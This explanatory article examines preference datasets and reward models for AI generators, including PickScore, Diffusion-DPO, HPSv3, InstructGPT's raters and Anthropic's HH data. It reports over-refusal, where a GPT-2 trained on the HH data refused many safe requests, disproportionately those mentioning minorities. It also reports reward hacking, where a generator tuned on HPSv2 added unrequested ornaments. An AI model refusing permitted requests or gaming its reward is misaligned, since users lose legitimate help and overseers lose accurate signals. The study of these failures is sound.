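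The user ID numbers, which the team called anonymised, hide people's names but link all the prompts one person typed. Someone who asks for a logo for their shop, a view of their home town and a portrait of their dog reveals a good deal about themselves to strangers. Niji's developers recognised one person from ratings alone, though only after 10,000 of them, and Pick-a-Pic published the prompts as well. Researchers still need the ID numbers to study individual taste, as Bai and colleagues did with their personal weights.

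The team released the data under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and sell it. Volunteers got a much clearer explanation than Midjourney's customers do, but their contributions are harder to withdraw, because the team could delete a prompt that somebody regretted only from its own copy of the data.

### Testing the claim that PickScore is superhuman

PickScore is the reward model that the team trained on these choices. It starts from CLIP-H, which turns a text into one list of numbers and an image into another. The score measures how well the two lists line up:

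score = T × (text list · image list)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and T is a learned scaling factor. Training follows the usual Bradley-Terry method, with a tie counted as half a vote for each image.

Some prompts have far more choices than others, so the team weighted each example in inverse proportion to the number of examples with the same prompt. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples, less than one pass through the data, and took less than an hour on eight A100 chips.

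PickScore then predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for chance. The team called this superhuman performance.

A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing if it names the wrong image. A program that always answers "tie" therefore gets half a point for every pair with a winner and a full point for every tie. It would score 56.8% if 13.6% of the test pairs were ties. The figure for chance probably comes from always answering "tie", because the team adjusted how readily each program called a tie, and a general predictor of image quality also scored exactly 56.8%.

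The best strategy under this rule isn't obvious:

expected points for naming A = P(user chose A) + ½ × P(tie)

expected points for answering "tie" = ½ + ½ × P(tie)

Naming a winner scores better on average than answering "tie" only if the chance that the user chose that image is above 50%. When the user's choice is a complete unknown, guessing a winner scores 50% on average and answering "tie" scores 56.8%. The team tuned the programs for this scoring but only gave the human experts a tie option. If the experts had no idea of the answer on 37% of all pairs and guessed a winner each time, this alone would have lowered their score by 2.5 points, which is the whole gap.

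The test was also small, with only 500 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of up to about four percentage points. The team reported a much smaller uncertainty of 0.142, but that covers only the variation between three training runs. The lead over humans may therefore be real, but it is small.

The "experts" were the authors' friends and colleagues, who saw the prompt but didn't know what its writer wanted. Someone who types "portrait of a wizard" may want a menacing book cover or a child's birthday card, and an outsider has to guess which. The team explained that "superhuman" meant better than a person who doesn't know the writer's idea, and took the experts' modest score as a reason to collect judgements from the people who wrote the prompts.

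That is a sensible reason, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. PickScore had no information about the writer's intention either, and its advantage probably came from training on half a million choices by similar people. The experts could have missed an answer because they misunderstood the prompt, their taste differed from the writer's, or the writer had clicked carelessly. Asking the writers to judge their own pairs again a week later would have helped. If they had matched their earlier answers 90% of the time, careless clicking could explain only a small part of the experts' errors. If they had matched only 70%, outsiders would be almost as good as the writers at predicting the writers' choices.

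PickScore can help compare generators and select images even if it doesn't predict preferences better than people do. The team used about 14,000 user choices to rank 45 combinations of generators and settings. PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the users' ranking, compared with 0.67 for HPS, a reward model trained on choices from Stability AI's Discord channel, and 0.31 for untrained CLIP-H. In a best-of-N test with 100 images per prompt, raters preferred the image PickScore selected to an ordinary single image 71.4% of the time.

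### Diffusion-DPO: tuning the generator directly

Bram Wallace and colleagues used the same data to tune image generators without a reward model. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, can't apply ordinary DPO directly because DPO needs the probability that a generator gives to an output, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model. A language model can multiply the probabilities of the output's tokens, but a diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time over T steps, so a picture's probability is the total over the countless paths that lead to it.

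The solution takes four steps, most of which Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, also set out:

1. Give scores to whole paths, and let a picture's score be the average over the paths that lead to it. Measure drift over paths too. Drift over paths is never smaller than drift over finished pictures, so the penalty errs on the side of caution. The DPO algebra then works as before, with paths in place of outputs.
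2. Break each path into steps. The log-probability of a path is a sum over its steps. The dataset contains only finished pictures, so the method creates approximate paths by adding noise to them.
3. Train on one random step at a time. The DPO loss curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the losses at single steps is at least as large as the loss for the average. Pushing down the larger quantity keeps a lid on the smaller one.
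4. Replace probabilities with errors. At each step the model predicts the noise in the picture, and the log-probability falls in proportion to the squared error of that prediction.

The result is the ordinary DPO loss with a different gap d:

d = k × [(old error on W − new error on W) − (old error on L − new error on L)]

W and L are again the chosen and rejected outputs. The old errors come from the frozen copy of the generator, and k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Suppose k is 1,000 and all the errors start at 0.1000. If training lowers the error on W to 0.0995 and raises the error on L to 0.1005, d becomes 1, the forecast rises from 50% to 73% and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. But d would also be 1 if the error rose to 0.1005 on W and 0.1015 on L, so the loss can fall while the model gets worse at reproducing both pictures.

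In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Diffusion-DPO to tune two generators, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), on 959,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. They then scored the images each generator made from 500 test prompts. They also tried training only on the winning pictures, and tested their own variant, Adaptive-DPO. ImageReward is another reward model, trained on crowd workers' choices.

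| Training | SD1.5: ImageReward | SD1.5: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.15 | 20.66 | 0.57 | 22.16 |
| winning pictures only | 0.33 | 20.98 | 0.61 | 22.40 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.23 | 21.23 | 0.86 | 22.66 |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.42 | 21.43 | 0.95 | 22.82 |

Diffusion-DPO raised SD1.5's PickScore by 0.57. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, users would be predicted to prefer the tuned model's image about 64% of the time. The prediction for SDXL is 62%. However, both predictions rely on a reward model, PickScore, and both it and the generators were trained on preferences from the same website's users.

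The second row weakens the case for the method. On SD1.5, copying the winners gave a higher ImageReward score than learning from the comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues thought the resulting pictures looked poor. On SDXL, copying hardly helped. The source of the pictures probably explains the difference. According to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), SDXL-beta and Dreamlike made the images in v2. SD1.5 can improve by copying pictures from better generators, whether or not anyone preferred them. SDXL has less to gain from pictures at about its own level, so it depends more on the users' choices.

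### Wrong labels and minority tastes

Some of the choices look like mistakes. For the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water", one user chose a picture that Zhang and colleagues considered obviously worse in quality and in how well it matched the prompt. Another prompt asked for a human girl who used to be a cat. When the researchers showed the two pictures for that prompt to 25 people, 18 preferred the one the user had rejected.

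To find out how much bad labels matter, they swapped the winner and loser in some of the pairs before training SD1.5. With the original labels, Diffusion-DPO had raised the ImageReward score on a separate set of prompts from −0.15 to 0.16. The score reached only 0.05 with 10% of the labels swapped, 0.00 with 20%, and −0.05 with 30%. Swapping a fifth of the labels removed about half of the gain, which is roughly in line with the Bradley-Terry formula. If 90% of people prefer one picture, swapping a fifth of their votes cuts its win rate to 74% and the gap in scores from 2.20 to 1.05.

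Adaptive-DPO tries to spot such labels during training and give them less weight. It compares the current model with averages of its earlier versions and computes a suspicion value for each pair:

suspicion = (1 − average forecast for the recorded winner) × variance of the predicted gap

weight = 1 / (1 + k × suspicion)

For SD1.5, k is 10, so a pair with a suspicion of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.17. The method also requires a larger gap on pairs that look reliable. With 20% of the labels swapped, Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34, better than ordinary Diffusion-DPO with the original labels.

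Because the two terms are multiplied, the measure can miss wrong labels. If every version of the model is equally sure that a label is wrong, the variance is close to zero and the pair keeps almost its full weight. Still, the researchers found that the share of swapped labels rose with suspicion, so the measure works on average.

A more serious objection is that giving some choices less weight treats careless clicks and unusual tastes alike. The 25 people who judged the cat-girl pictures were outsiders, like the experts who competed with PickScore, and the user who wrote the prompt may have chosen exactly what they wanted. Down-weighting such choices moves the generator towards the majority's taste, and the reward models used for testing can't measure the harm because they too learned an average taste. Personalisation would be a better remedy for that user.

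Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, start from a different problem, the cost of human labels. They let an AI model that can read images label most of the pairs. The AI has its own leanings, however. Qwen 2.5-VL, one of the models they used, cared more about a coherent style than the human raters did, and less about photorealism. So they use a smaller set of human labels to correct it:

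target = AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

Suppose that humans have labelled a quarter of the pairs, so the ratio is 4. On some type of pair, the AI gives picture A a 70% chance, but people choose A only half the time. The target for unlabelled pairs is 0.7. For labelled pairs, it is 1.9 when the person chose A and −2.1 when they chose B, which averages −0.1. Targets of 1.9 and −2.1 can't be probabilities, but the average over all the pairs is ¾ × 0.7 + ¼ × (−0.1) = 0.5, which matches the human rate.

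With a quarter of the human labels, the method nearly matched training on all of them. It also works with a poor AI labeller, provided that humans label a random sample and the AI hasn't already learned from their answers. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic's human choices, so it would be a bad labeller for that dataset. The correction also treats the human choices as correct, so it doesn't remove errors caused by carelessness.

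Other researchers have kept Pick-a-Pic's prompts and images but relied less on its users' choices. Wu and colleagues argue that a model learns little from a choice between two good pictures, and that a choice between two bad ones gives it no good example to imitate. They used a reward model to select 500 top-scoring pictures and trained SD1.5 to favour these over its own output. In a user study, people preferred the tuned model's pictures 75% of the time over those from untuned SD1.5, and 57% of the time over those from a strengthened version of Diffusion-DPO.

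*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) deals with the repeated prompts in the v2 data, which has about a million entries but only some 59,000 prompts. The researchers gathered all the images for each prompt into a list, scored them automatically and trained on the list. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026), the researchers point out that even the winning images may contain visible flaws, which a generator can learn to copy. They trained on real images instead and got competitive results. Their method also improved generators that had already been trained on preferences.

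### Sexual images and the dataset's withdrawal

The team had admitted from the start that some sexual content remained after filtering. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues at Harvard drew ten samples of 1,000 examples from the first version's training data, kept the image the user had preferred from each, and ran software that lists what an image contains. They found child sexual abuse material, pornography and sexualised pictures of women, girls and children.

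The phrase list had missed these because it checked only the prompts, many of which were innocent. The prompt "Japanese redhead woman", for example, had produced a naked figure.

Users did choose many of these images, as Abdel Magid and colleagues stress, but the site's design makes the choices hard to interpret. A visitor who got two sexual images could only pick one, declare a tie or change the prompt, and for ties the researchers kept one of the two images at random. The harm to training is the same however the winner was chosen, because a reward model learns to score the recorded winner higher.

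Some evidence suggests that this carries over into generators. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports more sexual images after tuning with PickScore than with HPSv2, a rival reward model, even when the prompts didn't ask for them. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) measures the effect of v2. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, a safety checker flagged 4.4% of images from untuned SD1.5 and 5.8% after Diffusion-DPO. On a safer set of prompts, the share rose from 1.0% to 1.3%. The paper calls the increase marginal, which it is in absolute terms, but nearly a third more images were flagged on both sets of prompts.

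Abdel Magid and colleagues sent the Pick-a-Pic team a list of the records they had flagged, and the team promptly took the dataset offline. Researchers have continued to use it. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on the first version, and *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) uses about 900,000 pairs from v2. Either old copies are still in use or the team has put some version back online. The MIT licence lets people who downloaded the files pass them on, but it doesn't make abuse images legal to possess.

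## HPDv3: screened raters and a filter for agreement

Each label in Pick-a-Pic was one visitor's choice, so a mistaken click looked the same as an unusual taste. Yuhang Ma and colleagues at Mizzen AI, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and other institutions tried to get cleaner labels for Human Preference Dataset v3 (HPDv3). They tested raters before hiring them, showed each new pair to at least nine people, and trained on the pairs where those people agreed. The dataset, described in *HPSv3*, has 1.17 million comparisons and 1.08 million images, ranging from the output of early generators to 57,759 real photographs.

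### The entrance test

Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, with what the team calls an 80% convergence rate. Each candidate rater then judged 20 of those pairs, chosen at random, and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16.

The binomial formula gives the chance of passing for people who share the artists' view more or less often:

| Share of pairs on which the person agrees with the artists | Chance of passing |
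|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The test is very good at keeping out random clickers, but it's nearly as good at keeping out attentive people with different taste. An attentive rater who agrees with the artists on 60% of pairs fails 19 times in 20. The test may even be too strict for artists. The team doesn't define convergence, but if it means that an artist sides with the panel's majority on 80% of pairs, a typical panel member would fail more than a third of the time.

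Gold-standard questions need near-certain answers, so it would have helped to use only pairs on which all 20 artists agreed. A person who gets many of those wrong is more likely to be careless than to have unusual taste.

### Nine to nineteen votes per pair

Raters who passed the screening made one overall choice per pair. The team set a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset and trained only on pairs with at least 95% confidence.

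It's unclear how the team calculated confidence. In one example from *HPSv3*, eight of nine raters agreed and the confidence was 0.98. In another, 18 of 19 agreed, but the confidence was only 0.95. So confidence can't simply be the share of votes. The team may have given some raters more weight, since it lists "capability" scores, but only one of the nine raters and three of the 19 had one.

Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2, the previous version. If these figures are the chance that two raters agree, they correspond to a typical split of about 86 to 14 in the new dataset and 72 to 28 in the old one. (The 76.5% presumably includes pairs that the team later dropped, because it is too low for pairs that all met a 90% threshold.)

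The team credits the improvement to the way it built the dataset. Better raters may well have contributed, but the pairs also changed. HPDv3 includes photographs from the top 10% of their category for beauty, and images from old generators such as GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.1. Almost anyone can choose between a fine photograph and a badly distorted imitation. Having the new raters judge a sample of the old pairs would have separated the two explanations.

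The team thanks a firm called Fuxi Youling Crowdsourcing for supplying "a substantial team of annotators and reviewers", but doesn't disclose what the raters earned, how the firm recruited them or what they agreed to. About 652,000 of the training pairs went through the panel, and raters averaged 5.7 and 9.6 seconds per choice in the team's two examples. At those speeds, the votes on these pairs alone would have taken between 9,000 and 33,000 hours.

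Basic facts about the raters are uncertain. The team reports that 56% were women and 89% were aged 18 to 40, and that they included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. But the team also says, in its list of limitations, that it did not collect or use information about age or professional expertise during annotation.

### A score with its own uncertainty

The team used these labels to train a reward model, also called HPSv3. It is built on Qwen2-VL, an AI model that reads text and images together. HPSv3 gives each image two numbers, a mean score and an uncertainty σ, and treats the true score as a random draw from a bell curve with that centre and width. The forecast averages the Bradley-Terry formula over all possible draws:

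P(A over B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))), where a and b are draws from the two bell curves

The loss is still −ln P(the image that raters preferred). A standard approximation makes the effect easier to see:

P(A over B) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−d/k)), where k = √(1 + π(σ_A² + σ_B²)/8)

Here d is the gap between the two means. If d is 2.2 and there is no uncertainty, the forecast is 90% for A. If σ is 2 for both images, k is about 2.03 and the forecast falls to 75%. This lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.38 if the label is B, but raises it from 0.11 to 0.29 if the label is A. Training therefore increases σ for images whose labels often contradict the forecast and decreases it for the rest, which limits the effect of a wrong label.

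The design fits poorly with the filter, because the team had removed disputed pairs from the panel's data, and the model would have learned most about uncertainty from those pairs. The loss also uses only the winner of each pair, not the vote count that the team had paid for.

But the new panel did not judge most of the training data. Of about 1.52 million pairs, 57% came from other sources: 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2, 150,000 from Midjourney users and 120,000 from the ImageReward dataset. The uncertainty helps most on data with a single rater per label, such as Pick-a-Pic. It raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs from 70.6% to 72.8%, and by less than one point on the three other test sets. People who use the model may never see the uncertainty, since the example code on the developers' *HPSv3* package page prints only the mean.

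### How well HPSv3 predicts, selects and trains

The team compared HPSv3 with older reward models on four sets of test pairs. One of those models, MPS, comes from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024).

| Reward model | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
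| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| MPS | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |

HPSv3 scores highest on three of the four datasets, but by a wide margin only on its own. Much of that margin comes from the larger network. When the team trained CLIP, the basis of PickScore, under the same conditions, it reached 63.5% on HPDv3, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3. That 76.9% is less impressive if the test pairs also met the 90% agreement threshold, because an ordinary rater would then match the majority about nine times in ten.

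The team built a more elaborate form of best-of-N sampling to select images. Four generators each make several images for a prompt, and HPSv3 picks the generator with the highest average score. That generator then makes a new batch, HPSv3 picks the best image, and the program adds noise to it and uses it as the starting point for the next batch. Over four rounds of this second stage, the average score rose from 11.59 to 12.84. This rise is expected because the same score was used to select the images, so the human comparison matters more. On 100 prompts, people preferred the images selected with HPSv3 to those selected with ImageReward 87% of the time.

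The team also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning with different reward models. The generator trained on HPSv2 tended to add meaningless ornaments, objects and spots of light that the prompt hadn't mentioned. This is reward hacking, in which a generator's score rises through changes people don't want. With HPSv3 the team saw much less of it, along with more natural colours and fewer distortions, although the evidence is sample pictures rather than counts.

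### What the filter removes

Suppose the team keeps a pair only if at most one rater dissents, which roughly matches its two examples. The chance that a pair survives depends on how the whole population would vote:

| People who prefer A | Kept with 9 raters | Kept with 19 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | less than 0.01% |
| 70% | 20% | 1% |
| 90% | 77% | 42% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 98% |

If 70% of people would choose A over B, a pair judged by nine raters has a one in five chance of passing the agreement filter. When it passes, the recorded winner is A about 99.8% of the time. A model trained on many such pairs would learn a gap of about 6.1 between the two scores, whereas the population's votes imply a gap of 0.85.

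If the 30% were careless clicks, this is a good outcome, even if the gap is now too large. But if they came from people who always prefer B, the filter has removed their preference from the data. The vote count is the same in both cases, so no threshold can drop the careless clicks and keep the real preferences. The entrance test had also already turned away many people with unusual taste, so some pairs that would divide the public probably looked unanimous.

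The team treats disagreement mainly as a problem of reliability. It concedes in *HPSv3* that raters often struggled to agree on subjective prompts and that this could make the dataset less accurate. But since every pair had nine to 19 votes, the team could easily have trained the model to predict the vote share instead of discarding pairs on which raters disagreed. A 12 to 7 split would then have counted as 63% for the more popular image. Careless votes would still have made the shares less accurate, but the minority's votes would have remained in the data.

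Some disagreements also come from the question itself. One rater may choose the picture that fits the prompt better and another the one that looks better, even if they agree on which is which. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* criticises earlier work for merging those two qualities into one overall score. HPDv3 also merges them, and Ma's team lists this as a limitation.

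### *The Scream* and the common standard

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used HPSv3 to score real artworks. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, a flower study by Renoir got 8.44 and a winter scene by Peter Max got 2.43. Typical attractive AI images get 10 to 15. About 10,000 real artworks also scored much lower than AI images.

I would be wrong to read these numbers as a verdict on Munch.

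HPSv3 was trained only on pairs of images made for the same prompt, so its training did not make scores comparable across prompts. The training data also included few paintings. Guo and colleagues accept that real art differs from what the model was trained on, but argue that failing to recognise respected art is a problem whatever the cause.

Their main experiment is more convincing because it compares images under the same prompt. They had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities people usually dislike, such as dim light, blur or a gloomy mood. Image generators made a picture from each original caption and another from its rewrite, and each reward model had to pick the one that better fitted the rewritten prompt. HPSv3 was right 38.1% of the time, PickScore 85.1%, and a version of CLIP with no preference training 91.3%.

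One prompt asked for a dim, lonely street with a barely visible red bus. HPSv3 scored the picture made from that prompt 11.89 and the picture made from the ordinary caption 14.56. If we ignore uncertainty in the scores, this gap corresponds to a prediction that 94% of people would prefer the second picture, even though it didn't follow the prompt.

Another AI model supplied the right answers, and it agreed well with human judges. Judging from the published scores, the requested picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a program that always chose the uglier picture would have scored very well. CLIP's 91.3% may therefore overstate its ability, but this imbalance does not easily explain HPSv3's preference for the conventional picture.

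The experiment doesn't show that the agreement filter caused this preference. Ma's team also told raters not to judge only by how well the image matched the text, and added photographs chosen for their beauty. PickScore's much better result is suggestive, because it learned from unfiltered choices by people who had written the prompts. Training HPSv3 with and without the disputed pairs would show whether the filter was responsible.

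When a prompt such as "a table set for dinner" leaves the lighting to the generator, following the majority's taste will disappoint the fewest people. That argument doesn't extend to the lonely street prompt, where the user asks for a different look. Guo and colleagues accept a common default as long as it gives way to explicit requests. They found that Google's Nano Banana followed the unconventional prompts best and could still make conventionally attractive pictures on request. About 64% of the time, DanceFlux, a generator tuned partly on HPSv2.1, failed to make a picture that fitted the unconventional prompt better than its ordinary picture did.

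### What the Discord users had agreed to

HPDv3 also contains 331,955 images that users generated with Midjourney on the chat platform Discord. Midjourney made four images for each prompt and the user selected one. Ma's team recorded that choice as a preference. The panel did not judge these images, so each label reflects the choice of one person, who knew what they wanted from the prompt.

Members of the same team had done this before in *Human Preference Score* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which extracted 25,205 choices by 2,659 people from the chat history of a Stable Diffusion channel. Each choice was a favourite image that the user had sent back to the bot for refinement. Other people guessed these choices correctly 42.0% of the time, against 26.1% for random guessing, so a panel of strangers would probably have disagreed with many of them.

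More than one team has done this. McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) published more than 500,000 prompts from Midjourney's public channels, with a numeric ID for each user and a separate list of the prompts whose images users chose to enlarge.

Midjourney's users knew that strangers could see their pictures. TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a history of the Midjourney Terms of Service* quotes a warning about this from August 2022. The current terms also let others use and remix whatever a customer posts in public. But customers grant the copyright licence to Midjourney and those it authorises, and the community rules forbid reposting other people's creations without permission. The terms contain no notice that outsiders may record which of four images a customer picked and train a model on that choice.

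Discord's *Developer Policy* (2022) prohibits mining or scraping anything on the platform. Its *Developer Policy* (2024) also bans training AI models on message content obtained through Discord's programming interfaces, unless Discord gives express permission. In *Important Policy Updates*, Discord tells users that it doesn't allow AI companies to train on their messages. Ma's team doesn't state when or how it collected the Midjourney data, or whether it had permission, so it's unclear whether it broke any of these rules. Pick-a-Pic's visitors, by contrast, had explicitly agreed to publication.

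The team restricts HPDv3 to non-commercial use, forbids redistribution and offers to remove content on request. But a copy listed on Hugging Face's *HPDv3* page carries the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. A Midjourney user who wants a picture removed would have to discover that it is in the dataset and then find every copy.

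## InstructGPT and its successors: paid raters for text models

Ma's team disclosed little about the people it paid to judge HPDv3. OpenAI disclosed more about the contractors who helped turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose these contractors, what it told them and how it used their answers.

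### Forty contractors and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies workers for labelling data. It looked at four things:

- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of several answers to a prompt
- how well they answered delicate prompts themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7
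- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech about

The rough cut-offs were 75% for agreement and a score of 6 for the written answers. The last question partly made up for OpenAI being legally unable to hire by demographic group.

Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model, typing them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI could use their data to train further models. Because the raters were judging answers to requests other people had written, OpenAI asked them to infer what the customer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

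Raters labelling the training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed the order because it "really" cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The resulting model usually followed instructions, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

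The researchers also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that their instruction caused this kind of hedging. If so, the labels reflected the researchers' instructions as well as the raters' own preferences.

### One ranking, up to 36 pairs

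OpenAI's raters didn't judge one pair at a time. They saw between four and nine answers to a prompt, gave each a mark from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all, with ties allowed. A ranking of K answers contains this many pairs:

pairs = K × (K − 1) / 2

Four answers to a prompt give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. OpenAI's 33,207 training prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before subtracting ties.

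Many of these pairs are redundant, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could hold. One mistake can also affect many pairs. For example, a rater who accidentally puts the best of nine answers last creates eight wrong pairs.

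When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by training on all the pairs from each prompt together and averaging their losses. This also took less compute, since the network processed each answer only once.

The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to about 84% of raters preferring one output and 16% the other in a typical comparison. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and these raters agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening evidently wasn't necessary for high agreement, although OpenAI had designed it largely to find people who noticed harmful content.

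To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so its data has the same weakness as Pick-a-Pic's.

### What the reward model changed

OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that the contractors had written. It then trained a reward model on the rankings and used RLHF to improve the imitation-trained model. Raters preferred the final model's answers to those of the imitation-trained model 73.4% of the time, which is the best measure of what the rankings added, and to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used in GPT-3's original training.

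The reward model was only moderately accurate, predicting raters' choices about as well as one rater predicts another. In a test with five groups of raters, it predicted the choices of the groups it was trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would have reached about 84%, if the typical split is right.

The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the original raters did, so the model hadn't just learned the preferences of the original 40. But both groups came from the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with contractors who followed their instructions, not with "human values" in general.

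### Anthropic's lighter checks

In the same year, Anthropic collected comparisons for its Helpful and Harmless dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It started with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later added people from Upwork. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the early data. Anthropic checked how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations were, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. It didn't select workers by the quality of their labels.

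The theory did not hold up very well. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, though the team suspected this sample was unusually poor. The team also noticed that workers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though it had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

Each worker chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at every turn and chose one to continue with. For the helpful part, workers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the better reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply, so the other counted as the harmless one. Anthropic did not define harm for the workers because it wanted variety. It collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

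Choosing the worse reply let workers push conversations to extremes, but the resulting data had few examples of good behaviour in difficult conversations. Anthropic's team recognised this and advised others to let raters choose the better reply.

For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 conversations in which the recorded winner was supposed to be harmless. Only 11.8% of the winners refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse.

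The auditors also blame the lack of a definition of harm. Some workers asked about violent crimes and others about what someone might write with alphabet soup, and the dataset weights all these conversations equally.

They then trained three small, older language models on the data. GPT-2 large refused almost nothing after training on the helpful part alone. After training on both parts, it refused 61% of unsafe requests, but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, compared with 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words for some minorities are more common in the harmless part of the data, so the model may have learned to associate those words with danger.

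Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such words reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe requests to 23%, which supports this explanation. The rate barely changed for Pythia, another of the three models. The test identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals it counted were probably confused replies like those the auditors had found among the winners.

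### HelpSteer3-Preference: specialists and the best three answers

NVIDIA released a much more carefully built dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and the translation company Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Raters of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. NVIDIA allowed them to search the web but not to use a language model.

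Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could also say that neither answer was valid, and one such vote removed the pair from the dataset. This option addresses the fault that the audit found in Anthropic's data.

If more than three people had judged a pair, NVIDIA kept the three judgements closest to one another. It discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. The remaining judgements had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

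Much of that agreement comes from the filter. If two people give a pair −2 and three give it +2, the filter drops the first two, and a three-to-two split becomes a unanimous result. Five people who flipped coins between −2 and +2 would pass every time, because at least three must match. NVIDIA partly credits the filtering for the high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control, but the kappa doesn't measure how much the original raters agreed.

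Preference strength is also hard to compare between the two suppliers. Scale AI's raters mostly answered −2 or +2, while Translated's gave scores closer to the middle of the scale. NVIDIA suggests that the suppliers may have trained their raters differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier.

NVIDIA trained one reward model on the English-language data and another on the multilingual data. It tested both on RM-Bench, a set of answers known to be right or wrong, and then used each to train a copy of the same 70-billion-parameter language model. It scored the resulting language models on MT Bench and Arena Hard.

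| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 8.29 | 62.4 |
| NVIDIA's previous one | 70.7% | 9.04 | 80.7 |
| English data | 79.9% | 9.24 | 87.0 |
| multilingual data | 82.4% | 8.81 | 69.8 |

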